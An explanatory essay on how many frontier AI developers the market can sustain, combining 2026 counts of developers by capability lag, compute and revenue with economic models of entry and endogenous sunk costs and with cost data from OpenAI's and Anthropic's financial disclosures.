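# How Many Frontier AI Developers Can Survive: Forecasts from Economies of Scale

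## What a frontier developer is and how many exist

Frontier AI developers are the organisations that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In December 2026 the leading ones are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models; and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini. A frontier model costs its developer billions of dollars before the first customer pays for it. This raises an old question in economics about how many companies a market can support when each must spend so much to take part.

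Published counts of frontier developers for 2026 range from three to 47, mostly because people define the term differently. A count can include the developers whose models come close to the best, those with the most computing power, those that take most of the revenue, or everyone who trains a language model.

### Models, computing power and costs

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, computers process huge amounts of text, images and practice tasks and gradually adjust the weights to improve the outputs. Inference is running the finished model to serve users. Training and inference both need compute, or computing power, which comes from specialised chips in data centres. Developers also use compute for experiments that never become products. The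 compute used for experiments and training is called R&D compute.

Training is a fixed cost, because it costs the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. The marginal cost is the chip time and electricity needed for each further answer. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) recounts the usual comparison with railroads, where the track is expensive and carrying one more passenger is cheap. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on a model and $20 a year on serving each customer. The total is $1,020 per customer with 10 million customers and $40 with 500 million. Large sellers can therefore undercut small ones, which is the basic reason to expect few frontier developers.

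The railroad comparison fits answering a single question better than carrying out a long task. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, paid an average of $10.04 per task in its main index with Claude Opus 5.5 and $1.27 with GPT-6.1 Sol. These prices include any margin the seller takes, but they suggest that the marginal cost of running agents, models that carry out work over many steps, is well above zero.

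Some developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify these open-weight models. Others keep the weights private and sell access. An open-weight release lets more companies offer inference but doesn't change how many can train such a model, so a count of "AI providers" can be much higher than a count of developers.

### Counting by lag

The most direct test of whether a developer is at the frontier is how many days it lags behind its rivals. A developer's lag is the time since a rival's model first matched the score of the developer's best model on a broad set of tests. Raschka (2026) measured this for open-weight models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using a long-run index from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the publicly available models with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese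 developer Moonshot AI, had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo had 323, and its lag was 177 days. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and a lag grows by a day every day until the developer releases a better model.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are much closer together. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on 18 November and came third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the highest score on the same index on 28 October was 59, for Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon. No rival can have reached Neon's level before that date, so in early December Google was at most about five weeks behind. The same limit applies to OpenAI and Anthropic.

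Which of the three is ahead depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record ECI score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law.

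If a frontier developer can lag by at most three months, three developers qualify on 3 December, and Moonshot misses the cutoff by two days. A six-month limit adds Moonshot and Amazon, and several others are close to the cutoff. Epoch AI gives ECI scores and release dates up to mid-August 2026, so the lags of the summer's releases can be calculated by subtraction.

| Developer | Best model by mid-August 2026 | ECI score | Lag at release |
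|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 133 days |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 150 days |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 161 days |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 181 days |
| xAI (owned by SpaceX) | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 188 days |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 189 days |

A strict six-month limit would include Meta and exclude xAI and DeepSeek because of a difference of about a week. The scores are too imprecise to support that distinction. If Muse Spark 1.2 had scored a tenth of a point lower, an OpenAI model from December 2025 would have matched it, and Meta's lag would have been 237 days. Epoch's 90 percent range for that score is more than four points wide. So if the summer's lags still roughly hold, a six-month limit gives seven to nine developers: the three leaders, Moonshot, Amazon, Alibaba and Meta, and perhaps xAI and DeepSeek.

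Google's row in the table looks odd because the company was back in the top three seven weeks later. Most of the explanation is in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which reports that Google had gone more than seven months without a new proprietary model above its small, cheap "Flash" class. When Google released Argon on 30 September, it matched GPT-6 Astra. Lags between published models therefore reflect release schedules as well as ability. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

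A model's ranking also depends on the choice of tests. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55 when Moonshot launched it on 23 October. That put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. Four days later, Artificial Analysis released a new version of its index, with 60 percent of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private. Kimi dropped to 46, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. Kimi scored 34 percent on scientific research tasks, compared with 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra, although it had the best result of any model on one of the coding tests.

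Part of the drop may come from tuning models to public benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight models are more optimised for benchmarks than closed ones, which would make their real lag longer than it appears, so I would not rely on Moonshot's 93-day figure.

More developers are competitive at particular kinds of work than overall rankings suggest. On the day Gemini 4 Carbon took first place overall, xAI's Grok 4.7, Meta's Muse Wonder and Kimi K3.1 Pro all beat it on a test of office work, according to Artificial Analysis' own figures.

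### Counting by computing power and by revenue

Counting developers by their spending on compute gives a different list. The OECD's policy brief on AI competition, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, cites estimates that the five largest US technology firms made $400 billion of capital investments in 2025 and would make $660 billion in 2026. Four of those firms, Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, train models. Adding xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, the last two of which rent much of their computing power, brings the count to about seven, all of them American. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, where several developers have to share it.

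Spending on data centres is a rough guide to who is at the frontier, partly because cloud companies build much of that capacity for their customers. Microsoft's latest model in Epoch's table dates from December 2024. Moonshot, by contrast, has a recent model but limited computing capacity. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand exceeded that capacity.

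Estimates for single training runs show the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that training DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, took about a fiftieth as many. The DeepSeek model still scores higher, because nine months of progress in methods made up for the smaller amount of computation. Epoch marks the Grok figure as speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap between the two runs.

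Counting by revenue is the hardest of the three counts, and no reliable total exists. The OECD says data on market shares are difficult to obtain. Google, Meta and Amazon sell or use their models within their search, advertising and cloud businesses, so outsiders cannot easily separate the models' revenue from the rest. A ranking by reported AI revenue would therefore tend to favour OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell little besides AI.

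### Why the OECD counts 47

The OECD's list is much longer than these. It included nine developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of active models that take in and produce text rose from 22 to 453, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent. Judging by these figures, the industry seems easy to enter.

New developers do enter easily, but well behind the leaders. Mistral, a French developer, released Mistral Medium 3.5 in April 2026, but OpenAI's o1 had achieved a higher ECI score sixteen months earlier. The chipmaker Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, was fourteen months behind. Such companies increase the number of language-model developers but not the number near the top. The OECD also credits open-source development with lowering the cost of entry, since newcomers can build on what others have published.

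The OECD also has a narrower count, of developers with a model on the "economic frontier", which consists of the models that offer the best quality available at their price. That count rose from two to eight in about three years. A cheap model of middling quality can qualify, so the eight developers put pressure on prices but can't necessarily build the best model. The same brief describes the market as "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few sellers dominate it, and the OECD considers this consistent with the count of 47.

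Economists have a standard way to put a few large sellers and many small ones into a single number. The effective number of firms is one divided by the sum of the squared market shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If all firms are the same size, the effective number, N, equals the number of firms. In an invented market where four developers have shares of 40, 35, 15 and 10 percent, the squared shares are 0.16, 0.1225, 0.0225 and 0.01. These add up to 0.315, and N is one divided by that sum, or about 3.2. Replacing the smallest developer with ten newcomers at 1 percent each would raise the number of firms from four to 13, but N only to 3.3. A merger of the two largest of the original four would cut N to 1.7. Many small entrants can therefore change a market's concentration much less than one merger between its largest firms.

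### A working definition

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains its own models and is independent of every other frontier developer. Its best available model must be no more than three months behind the best in the world on a broad index. A developer that takes longer to match the frontier is a follower.

The three-month limit is a judgement. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year from March 2023, but the longest lead since then in Epoch AI's comparison has been a little over three months, so a developer within that limit is plausibly one release away from first place. Goldstein and Salib also argue that matching the best model six months later is cheap. If they are right, a six-month limit would include companies that avoid most of the cost of frontier development, and paying that cost in full is what limits how many developers can survive.

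Developers are independent if they are under separate control. Two laboratories with the same parent count as one developer, because the parent can pool their budgets or close one of them. xAI is therefore counted together with SpaceX, and Google DeepMind with Google. Two developers linked only by a minority stake that brings no control still count as two, though the stake may reduce competition between them.

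By this definition there were three frontier developers at the start of December 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Moonshot narrowly missed it, and Amazon, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek were followers on the latest lags available for each. Goldstein and Salib similarly count "only three—maybe three and a half—players" in the frontier market. On 13 August the count would have been two, because Google was then more than five months behind. Google stayed in the industry throughout, so a change of one from one season to the next is weak evidence about survival. A sale, a closure or a lag that stays long for a year or more is much stronger evidence.

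## How economists estimate the number of firms a market can hold

The number of firms that can survive in a market depends mostly on what each must spend before its first sale, how much customers spend in total, and how far competition pushes prices down. The simplest estimate uses costs alone. Adding prices gives a formula in which the number of firms grows more slowly than the market. If firms can win customers by spending more on quality, the number can stop growing.

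### Minimum efficient scale

Suppose a firm has a fixed cost F and a constant marginal cost c for each unit it sells. Selling q units costs F + cq in total, so the average cost of a unit is

average cost = c + F/q

As output q grows, the firm spreads its fixed cost F over more units, and average cost falls towards the marginal cost c. Minimum efficient scale is the smallest output at which average cost is at its lowest, or within a stated margin of it. The simplest estimate of how many firms a market can hold is the market's total sales divided by this output. If a cement plant reaches its lowest average cost at 1 million tonnes a year and a region buys 6 million tonnes a year, the region has room for about six efficient plants.

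This works for cement because a plant has a limited capacity, and pushing past it raises costs. *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets* (Bresnahan and Reiss, 1991) uses a total cost of F + mq + kq², where the last term makes each unit more expensive than the one before. With F at 5, minimum efficient scale is 1.58 units if k is 2 and 0.71 units if k is 10. If k is zero, average cost keeps falling as output grows, and minimum efficient scale is infinite.

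For the cost curve F + cq, economists therefore have to choose a tolerance for how far average cost may exceed c. Coming within 10 percent of c means that F/q is at most 0.1c, so a firm has to spend at least ten times its fixed cost on serving customers (cq ≥ 10F). The earlier invented developer, with a $10 billion model and a cost of $20 to serve each customer, would need 5 billion customers, at an average cost of $22. With a tolerance of 50 percent, it would need only 1 billion, at an average cost of $30.

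In a market of 5 billion customers, the 10 percent tolerance leaves room for one firm and the 50 percent tolerance for five. The cost curve does not determine which tolerance is right. The method also leaves out prices, even though a firm far below minimum efficient scale can survive if the price covers its average cost.

### Natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. Goldstein and Salib give the standard test, which economists call subadditivity. For any way of dividing the market's output into q₁ and q₂,

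C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

where C is the cost of producing a given amount. With the cost curve F + cq, one firm pays F once and two firms pay it twice, while the cost of serving customers is the same either way. One firm is always cheaper, even if F is tiny.

So the size of the fixed cost cannot establish a natural monopoly by itself. It also matters whether marginal cost stays flat all the way up to the market's total demand. In Bresnahan and Reiss's example with F at 5 and k at 2, a single firm is the cheapest supplier only up to about 2.24 units. If customers want ten units, six firms can supply them more cheaply than any other number, although each of the six pays the same fixed cost. (The range in which one firm is cheapest extends beyond 1.58 units, where average cost starts to rise, because a second firm would have to pay F again.)

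The test also assumes that every firm sells the same product and has the same costs. If a second firm can cheaply imitate the first, as Goldstein and Salib argue AI developers can, a monopoly saves almost nothing. If the two firms' products suit different customers, closing one firm saves F but leaves some customers worse off.

A market is a natural monopoly when one firm could serve it at lower cost than several could. Several firms may still survive in such a market, depending on the prices they can charge.

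### Free entry with quantity competition

Economists usually assume that firms enter a market as long as they can at least break even. To find where entry stops, they need a model of how prices fall as more firms enter. The most common one is Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the price adjusts until everything sells.

Suppose customers spend a total of S on the product whatever it costs. If N identical firms produce Q units between them, the price is p = S/Q. A firm that sells one more unit earns p on it but pushes the price down slightly for all the units it already sells. Because total spending is fixed, the price falls by p/Q. The firm sells Q/N units, so it loses p/N on them. It keeps expanding until the net gain equals the marginal cost:

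p(1 − 1/N) = c

The gap between price and marginal cost is therefore 1/N of the price. Each firm has revenue of S/N and keeps 1/N of that after serving its customers, so it earns S/N² before fixed cost. Entry stops when this equals F:

N = √(S/F)

With S = 100 and F = 4, the market holds five firms. Each has revenue of 20, spends 16 on serving customers and has 4 left, just enough to cover its fixed cost. With a sixth firm, each would have only 100/36, or about 2.8, left to cover that cost and would lose money.

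If customers' spending quadruples to 400, the number of firms the market can hold only doubles, from five to ten, because each entrant also lowers the price. The price is 25 percent above marginal cost with five firms and 11 percent above with ten. If the fixed cost quadruples along with spending, the market still holds five firms.

Together, the five firms pay 20 in fixed costs, while a monopolist would pay 4. This market is a natural monopoly by the cost test, even though five firms break even in it.

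The square-root relationship does not depend much on the assumption about spending. *Market Size and Competition* (Grant, Kesternich and colleagues, 2019) works through the case in which demand falls linearly as the price rises. Each firm's profit before fixed cost is then proportional to the number of customers divided by (N + 1)² instead of N². If the number of customers quadrupled, a market that held five firms would hold eleven, compared with ten under the simpler formula.

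### Price competition

How hard firms compete on price matters more. Suppose the products are identical, all firms have the same marginal cost, and customers buy from the cheapest firm. As long as the price is above marginal cost, each firm can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the others. Firms therefore undercut each other until the price equals marginal cost, which leaves them nothing to cover their fixed costs. A second firm that expects this stays out. Collard-Wexler (2007), in *Static Entry Models*, concludes that such a market has one firm, or none if even a monopolist couldn't cover its fixed cost.

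A cartel would have the opposite effect. If the firms agree on a price that leaves them 20 percent of revenue after the cost of serving customers, each earns 0.2S/N and the market can hold 0.2S/F firms, a number that grows in proportion to the market. With F = 4, the three cases compare as follows.

| How firms compete | Firms at S = 100 | Firms at S = 400 | Firms at S = 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
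| Cartel that keeps 20 percent of revenue | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| Quantity competition | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Pure price competition | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tougher price competition therefore leads to fewer firms. Collard-Wexler credits the economist John Sutton with the point that a concentrated market can still be competitive. It can be hard to tell from the number of firms whether a market is competitive, since a single firm may have survived a price war or may never have faced a rival.

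Pure price competition is an extreme case, because few products are identical and few firms could serve the whole market at short notice. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) thought AI pricing was close to this extreme in November 2024, although they counted 16 laboratories that had passed the original GPT-4 by then. A market can have many firms and prices this low for a while if investors are willing to fund losses. The free-entry models describe how many firms the market settles at once investors stop funding them.

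The last firm left may not be able to charge whatever it likes. Bresnahan and Reiss mention theories of "contestable" markets, in which the threat of entry holds prices down. The threat is credible only if an entrant can leave without losing much. If most of the fixed cost is sunk, the incumbent can cut its price after the entrant has invested, so a cautious firm won't enter.

### Sutton's endogenous sunk costs

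The formulas so far treat F as given by technology. In many industries, though, firms decide how much to spend on research or advertising, and they spend more when there are more customers to win. Sutton calls this spending an endogenous sunk cost. *Natural Oligopolies* (Shaked and Sutton, 1983) showed that a market can have an upper limit on its number of firms when all customers agree on which product is better. *Product Differentiation and Industrial Structure* (Shaked and Sutton, 1987) developed the idea that some industries must stay concentrated no matter how large the economy becomes.

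A simple version of the theory gives an exact number of firms. Firms first decide whether to enter, then choose a quality u, which costs u^γ up front, and then compete in quantities as before. Raising quality by 1 percent raises the upfront cost by about γ percent. Serving a customer costs c whatever the quality. Customers still spend S in total, and they buy whichever product offers the most quality per dollar.

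**Step 1: profit for a given quality.** All products that sell must offer the same quality per dollar, so a product that is twice as good sells for twice the price. Higher quality therefore works like a lower marginal cost. By the same reasoning as before, a firm with a share s of total spending keeps a fraction s of its revenue after paying the cost of serving customers, so its profit before the upfront cost is S × s². If all N firms are equal, s is 1/N and each firm's profit is S/N², as in the earlier formula.

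**Step 2: what extra quality brings in.** Let one firm's quality be k times that of its N − 1 rivals. For every firm, marginal cost divided by price equals one minus its share. The firm's price is k times its rivals' prices, so one minus a rival's share is k times one minus its own. Since the shares add up to one,

s = 1 − (N − 1) / (1 + (N − 1)k)

If all firms start with equal quality and one improves its quality by 1 percent, its market share rises by ((N − 1)/N)² percentage points. Its profit before the upfront cost rises by 0.02S(N − 1)²/N³.

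**Step 3: when firms stop improving.** The same 1 percent improvement adds 1 percent of γF to the upfront cost, where F is now the amount the firm has chosen to spend. Firms stop when the gain equals the cost:

2S(N − 1)²/N³ = γF

**Step 4: free entry.** Firms enter until S/N² = F. Putting S/N² in place of F in the previous equation, S cancels and leaves 2(N − 1)²/N = γ, or

N + 1/N − 2 = γ/2

The number of firms, N, does not depend on the size of the market. N is 2 if γ is 1, about 2.6 if γ is 2, and about 6.9 if γ is 10. When γ is high, quality becomes expensive quickly, so firms gain little from outspending their rivals and the market has room for more of them.

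When customers spend more, each firm's upfront costs rise in proportion and the number of firms stays the same. With γ at 2, each firm spends about 15 upfront when S is 100 and about 58 when S is 400. Together, the firms spend 1/N of their revenue on quality, which is 38 percent when γ is 2 and 15 percent when γ is 10.

The fractions also matter, because a market can't hold 2.6 firms. With γ at 2 and S at 100, two firms would each earn 25, spend 12.5 on quality and keep the other 12.5. If a third joined on equal terms, each would earn about 11 but competition would push each firm's spending on quality to almost 15. The market therefore stays at two firms, which keep making a profit without drawing in a third. Small markets behave differently if there is a minimum cost of entry. If the most basic product costs 4 up front, the square-root formula applies until S reaches about 27, and the number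 of firms stops rising after that.

### What the result depends on

The exact numbers depend on strong assumptions: firms have the same costs, make one product each and choose quality at the same time; no firm can cheaply copy a rival's quality; total spending doesn't rise when products improve; and γ is the same at every level of quality.

The most important assumption is that higher quality raises the upfront cost but not the cost of serving each customer. If serving each customer also costs more with a better product, its maker can't match the prices of simpler products, and rivals can survive by selling those. Ellickson (2000), in *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry*, cites the economist Richard Schmalensee for the more general condition that market share must respond strongly to fixed spending.

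The basic result, that the market can't split into ever smaller firms, requires much weaker assumptions than the formula does. Ellickson restates a theorem of Sutton's that assumes only that a firm spending some multiple of any rival's upfront cost will earn at least a certain fraction of S, the market's total spending. Suppose a firm that spends four times as much as any rival always earns at least 20 percent of S. If the largest firm had only 1 percent of sales, no firm could afford to spend more than 1 percent of S up front. A newcomer could then spend 4 percent and earn 20 percent, so a market that fragmented would not last. The same is true of any market in which the largest firm has less than 5 percent of sales.

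A floor of 5 percent would allow many more than two or three firms. The theorem guarantees some concentration in large markets, but estimating a specific number of firms requires something like the formula and its assumptions.

### Products that differ

Customers often disagree about which product is best, and this makes room for more firms. Imagine M customers whose tastes lie evenly around a circle one unit long, with N firms at equal distances around it. Each customer buys one unit, and a product at distance d from a customer's taste is worth td less to that customer than a perfect match. A firm that raises its price loses only the customers who are nearly indifferent between it and a neighbour, so even pure price competition leaves a margin of t/N per unit. Each firm sells to M/N customers and earns tM/N² before fixed cost. The number of firms is

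N = √(tM/F)

With t = 1, M = 100 and F = 4, the market again holds five firms instead of one. As t approaches zero, the products become identical and the market can hold only one firm.

Differences between products also make the number harder to predict. A single firm can sell several products, so a town with six shops may have six owners or two. Ellickson explains that the theory then gives only a lower bound on concentration, so a market can be more concentrated than the bound but not less. The bound can still be well above zero when firms compete through endogenous sunk costs, if enough customers will switch to a better product.

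Car dealers in small American towns show how much this matters. Bresnahan and Reiss (1990) found that a lone dealer did not block a second from entering, and that the second dealer's entry did not reduce margins by much. In their 1991 study, the fourth dealer needed a much larger town. It was typically the second in town to sell General Motors cars, so it was the first to compete with another dealer selling the same company's cars.

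### Evidence from small towns

These formulas are hard to test directly because outsiders rarely know firms' fixed costs or margins. Bresnahan and Reiss's 1991 study avoids this problem by comparing the populations of towns with one firm, two firms and so on. If a second dentist appears only in towns with much more than twice the population needed to support one, a dentist with a rival probably earns less from each resident.

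Bresnahan and Reiss (1991) studied 202 isolated towns, typically county seats in the western United States, with an average population of 3,740. Each was at least 20 miles from the nearest town of 1,000 people and at least 100 miles from any city of 100,000. They counted doctors, dentists, druggists, plumbers and tire dealers from telephone books and trade listings, and visited some of the towns to check the counts. They then used a statistical model to estimate the population at which each additional firm would break even, allowing for differences such as local incomes, land prices and population growth.

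A lone druggist or tire dealer needed about 500 people. A doctor or dentist needed between 700 and 900, and a plumber at least twice as many.

To measure the effect of entry, they divided each break-even population by the number of firms, then divided the result by the same figure for one firm fewer. A ratio of 1 means the number of firms grows in proportion to population. A higher ratio means each firm needs more residents than it did with one firm fewer. The table gives their estimates for four trades, from a version of the model that omits variables with little effect. The last two rows give the predicted ratios under quantity competition, from the square-root formula and from Grant and colleagues' straight-line demand.

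| | Second firm | Third firm | Fourth firm | Fifth firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.98 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Dentists | 1.76 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Tire dealers | 1.85 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Plumbers | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| N = √(S/F) | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| Straight-line demand | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.15 |

Two doctors need almost four times the population that one does, as the square-root formula predicts. But from the fourth firm on, the ratios are close to 1 and below both predictions. Under the formula, a market must quadruple to go from three firms to six, while these estimates suggest that roughly doubling would be enough. At least in these trades, the square-root formula underestimates how many firms a growing market can hold. The ratios for druggists are closer to the formula's, at 2.08, 1.58, 1.16 and 1.03 in a similar version of the model.

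The high ratios for the second firm are harder to interpret, because that firm may need some of the extra population just to cover its higher costs. Ellison, in *Entry*, a lecture for an MIT economics course, reads the ratios as a drop of 40 to 50 percent in profit per customer in every trade except plumbing. That would be right if all firms had the same fixed cost, but Bresnahan and Reiss's tests reject equal fixed costs for every trade except plumbing. When they impose equal fixed costs anyway, the second-firm ratios for the other four trades fall to between 1.32 and 1.68, which implies a drop of roughly 25 to 40 percent.

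Grant and colleagues warn that comparing the second firm's ratio with the third's can mislead. With linear demand, the ratio rises from 1.13 for the second firm to 1.19 for the third, even though the third entrant reduces the margin by less than the second did. They recommend reading changes in the ratios as changes in competition only from the third firm onwards.

A ratio of 1 is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that competition has already pushed margins as low as they will go or that the firms run a stable cartel. To check, Bresnahan and Reiss telephoned tire dealers in the winter of 1990 and asked the price of one common tire size. After adjusting for quality, prices were about 8 percent lower in towns with five dealers than in towns with one, but barely changed between three dealers and five. They were another 20 percent lower in the San Francisco Bay Area, which has far more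 dealers, so prices in the towns had leveled off above big-city levels.

The method needs a clear boundary around each market. In a sample of less isolated places, the ratio for the second dentist was only 1.13, because residents could easily drive elsewhere. Ellison points out two other weaknesses. Many of the towns were shrinking, and a firm that has already paid its sunk cost may stay in a town that no newcomer would enter. Firms are also hard to count when, for example, a handyman does some plumbing on the side. Schaumans and Verboven (2011), in *Entry and Competition in Differentiated Products Markets*, extended the method to markets where firms' products differ and a new firm can attract new customers as well as take them from rivals.

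### Evidence on endogenous sunk costs

Small-town dentists can't win many customers by spending more up front, so they provide little evidence about Sutton's theory. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, first published in 1991, Sutton (2007) tested the theory on 20 food and drink markets in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The theory predicts that industries that advertise little, such as sugar and salt, can split among many firms in large countries, while industries that advertise heavily, such as soft drinks and breakfast cereals, stay concentrated everywhere. Comparing one industry across countries keeps the technology roughly the same while the size of the market changes. Sutton's statistical results and industry histories broadly supported the prediction.

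The theory also applies to research spending. In *Innovation and Market Structure*, Marín and Siotis tested it on narrowly defined chemical markets, using each market's research intensity, and found strong support for it.

Ellickson thought six countries were too few to test a single industry convincingly, and comparisons across industries depend on rough estimates of minimum efficient scale. He instead compared American cities, each of which has its own food retailers. Supermarkets compete by building larger stores with more products and by investing in distribution, while small grocery stores compete mainly on location. Ellickson estimated the lowest combined market share the four largest firms could have as cities became very large. This share stayed above 30 percent for supermarkets in both 1972 and 1998, but fell below 10 percent for small grocery stores.

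Sutton's theory predicts the difference between the two kinds of store. But the top four firms would also have a 30 percent share in a market with 13 equal firms, so the supermarket bound alone does not imply that only a handful of firms can survive.

Ellickson then studied how chains respond to each other in 320 metropolitan areas. Stores of the four leading chains were about 9 percent larger if one of the other three had a store in the same postal district, and about 19 percent larger if all three did. Larger cities also have larger stores and more rivals, so he used the size of rivals' stores in other cities to isolate the effect of competition, and still found that chains build larger stores when their rivals do. In Sutton's basic model, firms respond to a rival's higher quality by reducing their own. This evidence therefore fits the prediction that large markets stay concentrated but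 not the model behind N + 1/N − 2 = γ/2, so the exact numbers from that formula are less reliable than the bound.

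## What frontier development costs and earns

Until 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess at an AI developer's fixed cost, the F in these formulas. Then journalists obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, and Anthropic published a prospectus for its stock market listing. Neither document gives F directly, because both mix the cost of research with the cost of serving customers.

### Which costs are fixed and which are sunk

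A frontier developer has six main costs. The first two are compute for the final training runs of the models it releases, and compute for other R&D, which covers experiments, failed runs and models it never releases. The developer also pays researchers and engineers, buys data such as licensed text and practice tasks written by experts, runs inference for its users, and pays for sales and marketing.

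Research staff and data are fixed costs, like training and experiments, while inference costs grow with use. Sales and marketing costs are partly fixed. An advertising campaign costs the same however many people respond to it, but a salesperson can look after only so many clients.

Money already spent on research is sunk, apart from whatever a buyer would pay for the weights. Next year's salaries are not sunk, because a developer that leaves the industry can stop paying them. Whether compute spending is sunk depends on the contract. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity until May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Leaving would therefore cost Anthropic less than $4 billion. Without such a clause, the full price of a contract is sunk once Anthropic signs it, except for what it could recover by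 reselling the capacity.

Reserved capacity also makes inference look like a fixed cost for a while, because the developer pays for it even if customers don't use it. Over several years a developer can match its capacity to demand, so inference still counts as a marginal cost in a forecast of how many firms survive.

### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

Zitron (2026) published the main figures from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times independently verified them. The newspaper's own story gave the same totals, as Stan (2026) recounts in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

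| OpenAI, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue (mostly inference) | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

In 2025, OpenAI kept about 43 percent of its revenue after paying to serve customers. That margin would be healthy for a product with low fixed costs, but OpenAI's research and development alone cost $6 billion more than its total revenue.

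Of the $19.18 billion for research, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of compute at the time. Zitron thinks this was most likely the cost of training models. The other $8.6 billion must cover research staff, data and any compute from other suppliers, though the published figures don't separate these costs.

Press coverage often quotes OpenAI's net loss of $38.5 billion. That figure includes a large accounting charge that OpenAI recorded because financial instruments it had issued to investors rose in value. The charge was not spending on chips or staff, so the operating loss is a better guide to what OpenAI's business costs.

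### R&D compute against inference

Epoch AI has broken down the 2025 spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese figures come from documents both companies published when they listed their shares in January 2026. The Anthropic figures come from press reports, and Epoch calls them somewhat speculative.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
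|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4,500 million | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total spending | $9,700 million | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff and other | 30% | 43% | 38% |

Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai each spent more on R&D compute than on any other kind of compute. For every dollar spent on inference, Anthropic spent about $1.50 on R&D compute, MiniMax $3.70 and Z.ai $20. These ratios differ mainly because the companies' sales differ. Z.ai had few paying users in that half-year but still had to train its models.

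In absolute terms, however, Anthropic's annualized spending on R&D compute was about 11 times Z.ai's and 22 times MiniMax's. Both Chinese companies are followers, so we can learn little from their accounts about the cost of staying at the frontier.

Epoch's estimate for Anthropic, which implies $6.8 billion of compute spending in 2025, is fairly consistent with the later prospectus. Anthropic has since reported spending $4.4 billion in the first nine months, including about $2 billion in the third quarter. For the estimate to be right, it must have spent $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter, which is plausible because its spending was rising quickly.

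### Anthropic's revenue and compute in 2026

Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) gives second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion and compute spending of $5.6 billion. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to an amended filing cited in Rubio-Licht's *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (2026). Sacra, which researches private companies, puts compute spending for that quarter at $9.86 billion. The first-quarter figures in the table are the first-half totals minus the second-quarter figures.

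| | Revenue, $ billion | Compute and infrastructure, $ billion | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.50 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.08 |
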